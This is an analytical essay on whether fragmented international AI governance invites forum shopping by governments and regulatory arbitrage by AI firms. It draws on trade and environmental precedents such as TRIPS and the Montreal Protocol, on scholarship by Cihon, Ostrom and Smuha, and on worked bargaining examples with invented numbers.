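# Forum shopping and regulatory arbitrage as the case against fragmented international AI governance

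## Forum shopping and regulatory arbitrage before AI

Forum shopping is the practice of choosing among several bodies that could decide a matter, in order to get the decision one prefers. The phrase comes from the United States, where plaintiffs look for the court most likely to favour them. In international politics, it is mostly governments that forum shop, choosing among UN agencies, treaty conferences and trade talks. In regulatory arbitrage, a firm arranges where or how it operates so that more lenient rules apply to it. Both practices are far older than any attempt to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). They entered the debate over AI governance around 2019, when a few scholars began to ask whether international rules for AI should come from one central body or from many overlapping ones. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020)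 listed forum shopping among the consequences of having many bodies, but did not settle whether it would do harm.

Regulatory arbitrage and forum shopping are easy to confuse because both involve looking for favorable rules. A shipowner who registers a tanker in Liberia or Panama, so that the law there governs the ship instead of the law at home, is practicing regulatory arbitrage. The owner takes both countries' rules as given and picks one. A government that moves a dispute over shipping rules from one UN agency to another is forum shopping, and it hopes to change the rule itself. A single world body for shipping would remove the government's choice of forum, but it would do nothing about the shipowner unless its rules bound every country where a ship might register. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, raise the shipowner's kind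 of problem for AI, whose developers can work across many jurisdictions. They also warn of a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules one after another to attract or keep firms.

### Regimes and regime complexes

Political scientists use the word regime for the arrangements that govern one area of international relations. Cihon and colleagues use the political scientist Stephen Krasner's definition, in which a regime consists of the principles, norms, rules and decision procedures around which the parties' expectations converge. These include more than treaties, and some may be unwritten.

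Scholars used to study international regimes one at a time, usually a core treaty and the organisation that ran it. Raustiala and Victor, in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), argued that the growing number of international institutions had made this approach misleading. They found that ownership of seeds, plant extracts and plant genes was governed by at least five sets of international rules, which different groups of officials had negotiated in different places. They called this a regime complex, meaning several partially overlapping regimes on one issue, with no agreed hierarchy to settle conflicts between their rules. Cihon and colleagues use the term for three or more regimes whose memberships overlap and whose interactions may cause problems.

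Fragmentation, a looser term, means a patchwork of international bodies that work on the same issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. Centralisation means placing the governance of an issue under one umbrella body. Both are matters of degree. Trade is highly but not entirely centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO). There are hundreds of environmental agreements, and when two overlap or compete, neither has to defer to the UN Environment Programme.

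### The forms of forum shopping

Before the Second World War there were too few international bodies for anyone to shop among. Braithwaite and Drahos (2000), in the chapter *Forum-shifting and Contests of Principles*, trace forum-shifting to the period of American dominance that followed. A government facing defeat in one body can move the issue to another. It can also leave the body altogether, partly in the hope that the body will adopt friendlier policies to win it back, which is how Braithwaite and Drahos interpret the US treatment of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency. Or it can pursue the same agenda in two bodies at once, so that the two compete to please it. They also mention blocking, in which a powerful state keeps a body from ever taking up a threatening subject. Their fieldwork found one clear example of blocking, which concerned copyright at UNESCO.

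Cihon and colleagues count creating a new venue as forum shopping. The campaign against landmines did this when it left a slow-moving forum and obtained a ban through a separate agreement, the Ottawa Treaty. They also point out that a government under pressure at home may deliberately choose a weak forum, so that it can show voters some activity while giving up little.

### How intellectual property moved into the trade system

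The standard example, the history of patents and copyright from the 1970s to the 1990s, includes most of these moves.

*Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?* (Drahos and Braithwaite 2004) reports that people and firms from developing countries held about one per cent of the roughly 3.5 million patents in existence in the 1970s. Many of these countries had weak patent laws or none, which was legal. India's patent act of 1970 allowed patents on a process for making a drug but not on the drug itself, so an Indian company could sell the drug if it found another way to make it. Indian generic medicines soon sold for a fraction of Western prices.

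Developing countries took their case to the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD). In May 1972 UNCTAD called for a new study of how the international patent system affected the transfer of technology to poorer countries, with a view to revising the system later. Two sets of talks followed. UNCTAD hosted talks on a code of conduct for technology transfer, and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), another UN body, hosted talks on revising the Paris Convention, the patent treaty of 1883.

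Neither the code nor the Paris conference led to an agreement. WIPO dates the code negotiations to 1976–1985, and governments never adopted the code. The Paris conference opened in February 1980, and the United States was outnumbered there. By the mid-1980s developing countries made up two-thirds of the convention's members. They wanted wider powers of compulsory licensing, which lets a government authorise someone to use an invention without the patent holder's consent. American negotiators had come for stronger protection but ended up defending the protection they already had, with few allies.

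American drug companies and other industries concluded that WIPO would not give them what they wanted. The alternative was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade treaty that preceded the WTO. Edmund Pratt, the head of Pfizer, chaired the business committee that advised the US government on trade negotiations. According to Drahos and Braithwaite, a task force of this committee, led by the chairman of IBM, drew up a plan for the United States to seek a binding intellectual property code, with a procedure for settling disputes, in the next round of trade talks. Meanwhile, the United States would press countries one at a time and threaten trade sanctions against those that held out.

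The new round of trade talks began in 1986. *Technology*, a dispatch by the journalist Chakravarthi Raghavan (January 1989), reported a protest at UNCTAD by the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries. The group's spokesman wanted the industrialised states to finish the code and the Paris revision, both of which they had stalled, instead of pursuing uniform standards in the trade talks. The protest changed little, and in April 1994 more than a hundred ministers signed the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which sets minimum standards for nearly every WTO member and obliges governments to enforce them.

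Cihon and colleagues summarise this as a transfer from UNCTAD to WIPO and then to the WTO, with developed states pushing at each stage. The evidence for the move to the WTO is strong. The move to WIPO seems to fit their account less well, because developing countries themselves wanted the Paris Convention revised and the talks at UNCTAD and WIPO ran side by side for years.

Pfizer's behaviour also illustrates the difference between forum shopping and regulatory arbitrage. When it was losing sales to firms that worked under more permissive patent laws, it tried to change the rules everywhere, through the US government, rather than move somewhere with rules that suited it better. The rules it sought were stricter, at least for anyone who wanted to copy its drugs, which shows that forum shoppers do not always want lenient rules.

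### Why power matters, and what kind

The trade talks gave the United States more leverage than it had at WIPO. At WIPO the subject was patents, and a developing country could refuse without losing anything else. In the trade round, intellectual property was one part of a large package, and Raustiala and Victor point out that this let American negotiators tie it to market access, which other countries badly wanted. Some officials from developing countries later defended signing by saying they had won concessions on agriculture in return.

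The United States also applied pressure outside the negotiations. Its trade preference scheme let some 140 developing countries and territories export roughly 3,000 products to it duty-free. In 1984 Congress made intellectual property protection one of the considerations in granting this benefit. The 1988 Trade Act went further by making resistance to the United States in multilateral talks one of the conditions that could expose a country to a trade investigation, as a paper from GRAIN, a non-profit organisation that works on seeds and farming, explains. For a government facing this pressure, a multilateral agreement offered some hope of limiting what the United States could do to it unilaterally.

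A large market is not enough by itself. According to Sell (2010), in *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy*, the United States had an enormous market throughout but still failed twice, first with a code against counterfeit goods in the trade round that ended in 1979 and then at the Paris conference. In her account, American institutions made the difference. Congress and a coalition of industries gradually built intellectual property into trade law and into the work of the US Trade Representative, the official who negotiates for the country. One channel they used, the business advisory committee, grew out of a Nixon administration effort to offset the influence of labour unions and at first had nothing to do with patents.

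She also disagrees with Drahos and Braithwaite, who write that a small group of men captured American trade policy. She thinks simple capture is the wrong description, because government institutions helped bring together companies that had begun with different aims. Her account fits the two earlier failures better, since the industries' wishes alone cannot explain why the same country lost in 1979 and won in 1994. In both accounts, successful forum shopping took years of organisation by a state that could penalise countries that refused.

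### Weaker states shop too

Developing countries had forums of their own. In 1983, well before TRIPS, they used their majority in the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) to obtain an undertaking that plant genetic resources, including varieties improved by breeders, were the common heritage of mankind. Later, many of them came to see wild plants as a source of income and preferred to claim them as national property. They pressed that claim in negotiations that began as talks about conservation and led to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. The convention's rules on sharing the profits from genetic resources partly undercut TRIPS.

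Raustiala and Victor call this tactic strategic inconsistency. A group of states deliberately writes a rule in one forum that conflicts with a rule in another, to force the subject back onto the agenda. It worked even though the WTO and the biodiversity convention had broadly the same members. Trade ministries dominated the WTO and environment ministries dominated the convention, so the same government could hold different positions in each. *Forum Shopping in the Global Intellectual Property Rights Regime* (De Bièvre and Thomann, 2010) also lists the specialisation of government agencies as a reason for forum shopping, so the practice does not always require a government with a single plan.

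After TRIPS came into force, developing countries and allied non-governmental organisations extended their efforts to public health and human rights bodies, a strategy that legal scholars call regime shifting. They obtained new treaties in some venues, but only non-binding declarations or new readings of existing agreements in others. These gave them arguments and some room for manoeuvre, but TRIPS remained in place and enforceable through the WTO's dispute procedure. The United States had moved the main negotiation to a forum where the other side found it hard to refuse. Weaker states could contest the resulting bargain but could not make a similar move themselves.

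### Conflicting rules without any shopping

Treaties can also conflict when nobody is trying to exploit the gaps between them. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The ozone regime encouraged industry to replace those chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't harm the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. Governments later included hydrofluorocarbons among the gases to be cut under climate treaties, so one set of international rules favoured a product that another was meant to reduce. Cihon and colleagues treat this as one of the most notable failures of a fragmented system. Governments resolved the conflict only in 2016, with the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which phases the gases down over a long period.

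Raustiala and Victor found that such inconsistencies seldom lasted within a single regime, where the same negotiators could fix them. They built up between regimes, because separate negotiations ran on separate timetables with different ministries in the lead. Diplomats try to prevent this with savings clauses, which state that a new treaty leaves the obligations in an older one untouched, though lawyers dispute how well these work. A savings clause would not have helped with hydrofluorocarbons, because there was no climate treaty in 1987 for it to protect.

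### Who was working on AI in 2019

By 2019 AI had the beginnings of a regime complex. No organisation had been given the lead, and most of those involved predated the subject and had little power to enforce anything. The list in Cihon and colleagues includes:

- the International Telecommunication Union, the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, all UN agencies with an interest in some part of the subject;
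- the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes technical standards, and the UN agencies for shipping and civil aviation, with early rules or working groups;
- the parties to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, who were updating it for self-driving vehicles;
- the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which governments were discussing autonomous weapons;
- the UN's board of agency heads, which had the task of drafting a capacity-building strategy for the whole UN system, and a UN panel on digital cooperation that was collecting common principles;
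- the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, which agreed a set of AI principles that year and was host to talks on an international expert panel.

Their subjects overlapped. A self-driving lorry, for example, fell under both the road traffic convention and ISO's committees, and also concerned the labour organisation if it put drivers out of work. The number of initiatives was also growing quickly. Tallberg and colleagues count 166 from international organisations and 154 from national authorities between 2015 and 2021, using an inventory kept by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states.

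## The 2020 argument that many AI bodies invite forum shopping

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp presented their argument at a conference on AI, ethics and society in New York in February 2020. Later that year they published a second version, *Fragmentation and the Future*, in the journal *Global Policy*. In both versions they took their evidence from older subjects such as trade and the environment.

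The two papers differ only slightly on forum shopping. The conference paper's abstract says a "well-designed" body may be able to deter it, while the journal article's abstract says "a centralised body" may be able to. On its own, the second wording would be a stronger claim for centralisation. But the journal article still lists forum shopping among the considerations that depend on a body's specific design, so the change probably means little. Both abstracts add that forum shopping can be beneficial. The journal article also applies the argument to high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

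In 2019 all three authors signed a submission to a UN panel, calling for specialised, centralised agencies for AI. Cihon had also written a report in favour of global technical standards, which the conference paper cites among the more decentralised approaches. In their 2020 work, they set out to check both kinds of proposal against the history of international organisations.

They weighed six considerations. A central body would have more political power, and taking part in it would be cheaper for governments and campaigners than taking part in many bodies. But it might be slow to set up (the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force) and too rigid to adapt afterwards. It would also have to trade strict rules against wide membership. They thought forum shopping and policy coordination could count for or against a central body.

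### Where governments and firms choose to engage

A government can only take part in a single body or stay out of it, but when there are several, it can go to the one where it has the most influence or retreat to one with little power. Cihon and colleagues think governments may do this even when an issue clearly belongs with a particular body. They warned that forum shopping could delay or stall rules as well as weaken them, and that delay matters most for urgent problems, which they thought included the possible development of high-level machine intelligence.

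They extended the argument, more tentatively, to companies. Leading AI firms had representatives in the OECD's expert group on AI, which worked on the principles the organisation adopted in 2019, but did not seem to give the same priority to UN meetings such as the Internet Governance Forum. The authors thought it plausible that firms gain influence by attending some forums and not others.

The evidence supports the part of this argument about the OECD. The OECD's list of members includes people from IBM, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI. USCIB, an American business association, reported in 2019 that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had "actively shaped" the text. USCIB had an interest in telling its members this, but the list makes the claim believable.

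It is less clear whether this was forum shopping. Business has a standing advisory body at the OECD, and the people from IBM and Microsoft sat in the group as its delegates. Those from DeepMind and OpenAI were invited experts, so the OECD chose some of the participants itself. The group also included trade unionists, privacy campaigners and an assistant director-general of UNESCO, so firms are unlikely to have joined it to avoid critics or the UN. The Internet Governance Forum is also unlikely to be the stricter venue that firms were avoiding because, as Cihon and colleagues point out, it has no mandate to consolidate principles, let alone negotiate agreements. Firms that wanted to influence international rules in 2019 had good reason to go to the OECD because it was writing some.

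The paper's point about power seems firmer. It compares great powers' position in forum shopping to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer who can dictate terms to the sellers. International bodies want members and relevance, and an AI body that the leading AI countries ignore will struggle to be relevant. Bodies competing for the same few participants therefore have a reason to offer them easy terms. AI has few such buyers, because few countries and companies hold much of the world's computing power and machine-learning expertise.

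Having many forums also favours rich governments and large companies, which can send people to every meeting, while each additional forum stretches small states and campaign groups further. Cihon and colleagues already saw this in AI, where civil society organisations faced simultaneous meetings in different parts of the world.

Countries would still be unequal under a single body, since a country with most of the computing power would have a strong bargaining position there too. A second body would add to that advantage by letting the country go elsewhere if it disliked the terms.

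### A bargaining example

Invented numbers can illustrate how much that alternative is worth. Suppose governments are negotiating rules for AI, and one strong state is home to most of the leading developers. Score the strictness of an agreement from 0 to 10. Joining gives the strong state benefits worth 6 points, such as influence over other members and foreign trust in its products, and each point of strictness reduces that value by 1. If only one body exists and the strong state gets nothing by staying out, it will accept any strictness up to 6. The other governments would prefer 8 but settle for 6.

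Now a rival body offers membership at a strictness of 4. If belonging to the rival also brings a benefit of 6, the strong state would gain 2 points by joining. It will no longer accept a strictness of 6 at the original body, because that would leave it with no gain. It will accept at most 4, which gives it the same 2 points. The other governments must either lower the strictness to 4 or carry on without the strong state. If they lower it, the strong state gets its way without joining the rival body, and the historical record would show no change of venue.

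The rival's effect depends on how good a substitute it is. If fewer countries belong to it, so that joining brings a benefit of only 5, the strong state gains 1 point there and will accept a strictness of 5 at the original body. If joining the rival brings 4 or less, the state gains nothing there, and the original body can hold out for 6 as before. This suggests that a well-designed central body might deter forum shopping by offering states something they will not find elsewhere, since it cannot forbid them to set up another organisation. The WTO may come closest to doing this. Cihon and colleagues report that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules.

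The example favours the single body, however, because it assumes that the strong state wants an agreement badly enough to accept 6. When it doesn't, it can get lenient terms even if there is no rival body. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change expected trouble in the US Senate, so they chose a system of national pledges with few legal obligations, which the president could join without the Senate's approval. Cihon and colleagues judge that this weakened the agreement for everyone, and the United States later left anyway.

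In the same example, forum shopping can also produce a stricter rule. Suppose the original body works by consensus and the strong state will accept no binding rule. Every member has a veto, so the result is 0. A majority of governments then leaves, opens its own negotiation and agrees on a strictness of 7 without the strong state. The campaign against landmines succeeded in roughly this way, and frustrated campaigners have threatened to do the same with autonomous weapons.

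The world's gain depends on which states stay behind. If the strong state accounts for 60 per cent of the activity to be governed, the new treaty covers the other 40 per cent, and average strictness is 2.8. That is better than deadlock but worse than a universal agreement at 4. The departing majority would have to account for more than about 57 per cent of the activity for its treaty to do better than the universal agreement on this measure. The average is a crude measure. Strict rules for everybody else may achieve very little against a danger that one developer could cause alone. A treaty might also influence countries that never sign it, if it covers a weapon that armies come to find shameful.

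Even a lenient forum can be useful. Cihon and colleagues mention the US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, which some scholars credit with bypassing deadlock in the UN climate talks and obtaining non-binding commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. A state that would never have accepted strict commitments may still accept weaker ones in a lenient forum. Whether that is a loss or a gain depends on what the state would have done without the lenient forum, which is usually hard to know.

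### Conflicting mandates and uncovered problems

Bodies can also interfere with each other's work without any forum shopping, as they did over the refrigerant gases that replaced ozone-depleting chemicals. Cihon and colleagues thought the risk was considerable for AI because so many of its uses depend on the same inputs. A rule on computing power or data would affect almost all of them. If separate organisations govern AI in vehicles, weapons and labour, any one that regulates computing power will also be making policy for the others. Cihon and colleagues cite the internet as a precedent, since separate venues deal with its technical standards, cybercrime, human rights and warfare. Tallberg and colleagues also expect legal inconsistencies in AI governance and connect these with forum shopping by self-interested actors.

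The opposite problem is a danger that no body covers. Cihon and colleagues named two, AI-enabled cyberwarfare and high-level machine intelligence, which they thought international law did not clearly cover. No existing organisation was obliged to address what the others had left out.

A central body may not have filled these gaps. States with a technological lead had broadly opposed both a ban on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare, and the same states would have belonged to a new organisation. The paper acknowledges that the problem may be geopolitical rather than structural, in which case centralisation could make things worse by using up scarce political attention and taking talks away from experienced bodies.

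### The polycentric reply

The best-known theoretical case for many bodies comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied polycentric governance, in which many centres of decision are formally independent but take account of one another. *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (Ostrom 2010) applied the idea to the climate. Ostrom thought that the world needed a global treaty, but that doing nothing until it arrived was the riskiest course of all. Many analysts, by contrast, believed that nobody would cut emissions until an enforceable global treaty made them.

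Ostrom's evidence began with American cities. In the 1950s, many scholars considered it chaotic for a metropolitan area to have so many separate governments. Ostrom and her colleagues compared police departments that served similar neighbourhoods, and never found a large department that outperformed smaller ones in the same area at direct services to citizens. In a further study of 80 metropolitan areas, they found that departments rarely duplicated services to the same people. Ostrom concluded that separate units can use local knowledge, try different methods, monitor each other and copy what works.

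She saw the beginnings of such a system in climate policy. More than a thousand American mayors had pledged to cut their cities' emissions, and ten eastern states had begun auctioning permits to emit carbon dioxide. In 2005, representatives of 18 large cities met in London to compare policies, and the mayors looked at the results of London's charge on driving in the centre. For AI, the equivalent would be several bodies trying different rules while nobody yet knows enough to write a single set for the world. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* makes this argument and calls consolidation premature.

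The police studies are a limited answer to the worry about forum shopping, because each department had its own territory and suspects could not choose between departments. Governments often belong to several international bodies and can choose between them. Local climate measures also tend to bring local benefits, as when a family insulates its house and saves on heating. A government that restrains its own AI developers before others do may benefit too, for instance from safer products, but the benefit is less certain and rival governments may not be willing to wait for it. Ostrom also thought people could build trust in each other's compliance more easily in small and medium-sized groups. The main AI powers are few, but they do not trust each other much.

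Ostrom concluded that self-organised, polycentric systems "are not a panacea" and listed further drawbacks, including inconsistent policies, free riding and unqualified certifiers. Some makers of refrigerant gases could earn almost twice as much from carbon credits for destroying a by-product as from selling the gases, and some seemed to be producing the by-product mainly for the credits. She also discussed leakage, in which strict climate rules in one place push production to countries with weaker ones. Leakage is regulatory arbitrage, since the factory moves while governments stay in the same forums. Polycentric governance has no particular remedy for it. When Ostrom wrote about wealthy people escaping to tax havens, she mentioned a larger unit as the remedy.

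Zelli and van Asselt (2013) were harsher. In *The Institutional Fragmentation of Global Environmental Governance*, they complained that scholars who favour this approach tend to assume that "the invisible hand of a market of institutions" will distribute tasks well, a line that Cihon and colleagues quote. The criticism seems a little unfair to Ostrom, who had done decades of field research, although little of it concerned anything as large as relations between states.

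Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009), in *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, distinguish types of fragmentation. In the mildest, nearly every country belongs to one core institution, and other institutions are closely tied to it, as with the ozone treaties. In the most severe, largely unconnected institutions have conflicting rules and major countries back different ones, as with the biodiversity convention and TRIPS. The UN climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified, fall in between. Biermann and colleagues argue that moderate fragmentation may have significant costs and significant benefits, but that a high degree of it is likely to make governance work less well overall.

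### Why the authors did not call for a central body

Cihon and colleagues accepted that separate bodies sometimes organise themselves. Several international organisations began to reduce greenhouse gases within their own fields, often at the request of the UN climate convention's members. The GATT and various regional and sectoral trade treaties came together in the WTO, but this took decades, including many years of forum shopping and inaction. Cihon and colleagues could not tell whether the various AI bodies would organise themselves or conflict.

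They also did not trust governments to design a good central body. A bad one, they wrote, could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". A body that did little but survived could obstruct better efforts, and one that failed in public could discredit later proposals that deserved a hearing. They thought that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but declined to recommend that governments create one yet.

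*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of a newer international body, summarises their conclusion as being that fragmentation has real costs but also real benefits, since competing forums can experiment and adapt. That summary is fair, though it sounds more confident about the benefits than they were. Maas has since argued more plainly against insisting on a single treaty. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, a post about his 2025 book, he maintains that a regime can be effective without being a centralised, worldwide and comprehensive treaty.

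### How to tell whether forum shopping does harm

Since they expected fragmentation to last, Cihon and colleagues proposed that somebody should monitor it. They suggested three questions:

- Conflict: how far do the principles and rules of different bodies contradict each other over time?
- Coordination: are the bodies taking steps to complement each other, for example through liaison arrangements or joint projects?
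- Catalyst: are they organising themselves to fill gaps before the problems become serious?

To answer these questions, the authors suggested surveys of experts and officials, maps of which bodies cite which, and software that checks whether statements in different documents contradict each other. They proposed that the OECD's AI policy observatory or the UN's board of agency heads should regularly review the results as a basis for deciding whether to centralise. A weakness of the proposal is that both belong to organisations with a stake in the answer. Maas developed a fuller framework in his doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, submitted in September 2020. The framework covers a regime's origins, its structure, its evolution, the effects of its organisation and the strategies that might keep it coherent.

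Other researchers have since done parts of this work. According to the *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* study, a 2025 analysis of more than a hundred institutions found that they have no hierarchy, are concentrated in Europe, and often do much the same job. Such overlap makes forum shopping possible, but it is not evidence that any government has done it. Researchers at the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies. They describe the pattern as "different approaches, shared priorities", although the prevailing view had led them to expect a split along geopolitical lines.

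Agreement between documents is weak evidence that forum shopping has done no harm. In the invented example, the original body lowered the strictness of its rules from 6 to 4 to keep the strong state, and the two bodies ended up with equally strict rules. Someone comparing the texts would find no conflict and might count the match as good coordination. When the majority left and agreed on 7, the same comparison would show more conflict, although the rules had become stricter for most countries.

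To establish that forum shopping did harm, one has to look at particular decisions. Four things would need to be true:

- The government or firm had a real choice of venue. At least two bodies were able and willing to take up the matter, and it could have taken part in either. A threat to use the other body counts, even if nobody carried it out.
- It avoided a stricter venue, or used the alternative to extract concessions there. The stricter venue must have had some prospect of producing stricter rules. A body with a broad mandate and a permanent deadlock does not qualify.
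- It did so because the other venue was more lenient. Speed, expertise, cost and an invitation are all ordinary reasons for preferring one body to another. Negotiating records, internal documents or the accounts of people who were present would be better evidence than the choice itself, since officials seldom give leniency as their public reason.
- The result was weaker than it would otherwise have been. Earlier drafts can help here, and so can the positions that the same government took elsewhere. If it was blocking strict rules in every forum, moving the talks may have changed very little.

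The last condition will usually be the hardest to meet, because nobody can observe the agreement governments would have reached without the alternative. The move of patents into the trade system is well documented, but it would not meet the leniency condition, because its backers wanted stricter rules.

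## The argument that AI firms will move to lenient jurisdictions

Regulatory arbitrage can happen whenever some countries have more lenient rules than others, even without competing international bodies. The United Nations University, a UN research institution, thinks the many layers of AI governance encourage it, because developers may find one jurisdiction's safety audits or compliance requirements too burdensome.

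Whether AI firms will move depends on how much moving would cost and whether it would free them from the rule they want to avoid.

### An early call for a world AI organisation

Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018) made one of the first proposals for a central AI body in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They reasoned that because AI has effects across borders, purely national rules tend to conflict, which creates difficulties for anyone subject to more than one of them. They wanted international coordination from the start, because governments would find it politically difficult to withdraw diverging policies they had already adopted.

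They proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization, which would bring together governments, industry and academics. They saw reasons to give it binding powers, because violations would be hard to detect and countries would be tempted to cheat, since AI was likely to change the balance of power between them. But states would be reluctant to hand over decisions that touched on national security, and nobody yet knew exactly which problems needed rules. They therefore suggested that it begin informally, with recommendations, guidelines and standards, and perhaps become more formal later, as the GATT had when it became the WTO.

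Two years later, in a revised version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) wrote that a new body was not necessarily the best option and certainly not the only one. The OECD had opened its AI policy observatory, UNESCO had started to draft standards on AI ethics, France and Canada were setting up a Global Partnership on AI, and Dubai hosted an annual roundtable. If one of these could do the job, they wrote, adding another institution would be "counterproductive". They still wanted one intergovernmental organisation to take the lead.

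Neither version says much about firms moving. They describe firms that suffer from having to obey several countries' conflicting laws, which is close to the opposite of arbitrage, where firms profit from the differences. Their organisation would also have been a weak remedy for arbitrage in its early years, because governments could have ignored its recommendations. They seem to have recognised the general difficulty, because they expected that strong collective oversight and enforcement would probably be essential in the long run.

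### Tiebout's towns and Smuha's five conditions

Smuha (2021), in *From a ‘Race to AI’ to a ‘Race to AI Regulation’*, asked whether countries compete through their AI rules and whether they should. The theory of regulatory competition goes back to the economist Charles Tiebout, who in 1956 described how towns attract residents through local policies. For example, families willing to pay high taxes for good schools can choose a different town from families who want low taxes.

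Later writers applied the idea to regulation in general. In their theory, governments offer rules much as companies offer products, and firms and people go where the rules suit them. Governments experiment, see what works and adjust, and ideally they discover the best rules, a process scholars call a race to the top. This competition works because firms and people are free to leave, the same freedom that worries people about AI firms.

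The ideal case requires several things to be true, and Smuha took five of them from the literature and checked each for AI.

Firms can choose between regulators only if power is decentralised. This condition held because no international organisation had imposed binding AI rules on states or could interfere with the rules they made.

Firms and governments also need good information about how well each country's rules work. Smuha thought they often lacked it in practice, though they had it in theory. AI falls under privacy, liability, tax, competition and many other kinds of law, which interact in complicated ways. Those who can afford a team of specialised lawyers have a large advantage. Inventories of national policies, such as the OECD's, help somewhat.

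Governments must be able to change a rule quickly when they see a better one. States are slower at this than towns, and the EU is slower than most because its 27 member states have to cooperate. An agency with delegated powers can sometimes act faster than a legislature.

The argument holds only if moving is cheap, and Smuha thought the costs were unlikely to be negligible. Companies that put AI into physical products often depend on large factories, and others need extensive energy infrastructure to store and analyse data. The law in either country may make it hard to transfer a company's legal home, and immigration rules may prevent its staff from following.

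Finally, one country's rules should not have large effects on others. Smuha expected much of the harm from unregulated AI to occur in the country that left it unregulated, giving that government a reason to act. But a government lacks this reason when the harm occurs only abroad, as when a state uses AI to meddle in foreign elections, attack foreign computers or fight a war. It also lacks this reason when it does not regard the result as harm, for instance because it places little value on individual privacy.

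Smuha concluded that it was "doubtful" whether the conditions held. She also found no good data on the two that matter most for arbitrage, namely how easily firms could switch countries and how large the spillovers were.

Her conditions describe what would make competition turn out well, so their absence does not show that it will turn out badly. If moving is expensive, for example, firms cannot push governments towards better rules by leaving, but their threats to leave are also less convincing. Spillovers, however, can do damage even if no firm moves. A firm may also not need to move the whole company. It can keep its headquarters and most of its staff where they are and rent computing power in another country, which may be enough to avoid a rule on how it trains its models.

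### Whether a race to the bottom has begun

Smuha judged that the feared race to the bottom had not yet fully happened. Governments and companies increasingly believed that people would not adopt AI they did not trust, and that some regulation would therefore be worthwhile. A survey by the consultancy Capgemini had found that consumers were more loyal to companies whose use of AI they considered ethical, and more willing to spend money with them. Microsoft and IBM had called for binding rules. Many countries had also adopted privacy laws similar to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), despite complaints that the GDPR put European firms at a disadvantage.

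The privacy laws seem to be the best of this evidence because countries made them stricter while competing for the same industry. Consumers' survey answers may not match what they buy, and a company that asks for regulation may be hoping for rules that suit it. Smuha noted that most of the AI requirements governments were adopting at the time were voluntary guidelines. With so few binding AI laws, countries had little need to undercut each other.

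Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, is much more pessimistic. He argues that since 2022 many policymakers have come to treat safety rules as a handicap in a race between nations. In 2025 the US Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that without it the country would lose to China. The measure did not become law. Abiri thinks deregulation would be a mistake even for a government that cared only about national security, because leads in AI do not last. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

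If Abiri is right, a race to the bottom can happen without regulatory arbitrage. A government that fears falling behind a rival may loosen its rules even if none of its firms could realistically leave, and making relocation harder would not prevent that.

### Rules tied to a place and rules tied to a market

How much a firm gains by moving depends on what the rule applies to. Some rules apply where the firm does its work. A government might require a licence to train a very large model on its territory. Copyright law is similar, since it generally covers copying within the country, and a developer can copy training data onto servers elsewhere. Other rules, known as market-access rules, apply wherever a product is sold, regardless of where its maker is based. Safety standards for imported toys work this way.

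The EU's AI Act relies heavily on market access. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), the act is meant to treat providers inside and outside the EU equally, and it requires those outside to appoint a representative within the EU. Some scholars see these provisions as an attempt to eliminate regulatory arbitrage, but the paper argues that similar opportunities remain.

Suppose an AI firm earns 100 a year after its ordinary costs, and 20 of this comes from a strict market where compliance costs 3. The firm keeps 97 if it complies and 80 if it leaves the market, so it complies. Moving its headquarters to a lenient country would save it nothing, because it would still have to spend the 3 to sell in the strict market, and it would also have to pay for the move.

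Suppose the firm develops its models in the strict country and the rule applies to development there, wherever the firm sells the result. If complying costs 3 a year and working elsewhere costs an extra 1, the firm saves 2 a year by moving. If working elsewhere costs an extra 5, it stays. It may threaten to leave in either case, and the government may not know which figure is correct.

Under a market-access rule, the firm can also give up part of the market. Suppose a new feature would earn 2 in the strict market, but making it comply would cost another 3. The firm withholds the feature there and sells everything else, so customers in that market go without the feature. This is easily confused with regulatory arbitrage, in which the firm would offer them the feature under more lenient rules. Whether customers are worse off without the feature depends on whether it was useful or dangerous.

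Small countries are in a weaker position. If the firm earns only 2 in a country, a compliance cost of 3 would lead it to withdraw the product entirely. Such a country might do better to copy the rules of a large market, so that the firm can meet both sets of rules with the same work.

The calculation assumes that the firm obeys the law, but breaking it can cost less. If compliance costs 3 and a violation carries a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 20, the firm would pay an average of 2 in fines. A market-access rule with weak enforcement can therefore fail even if no firm moves or withdraws anything.

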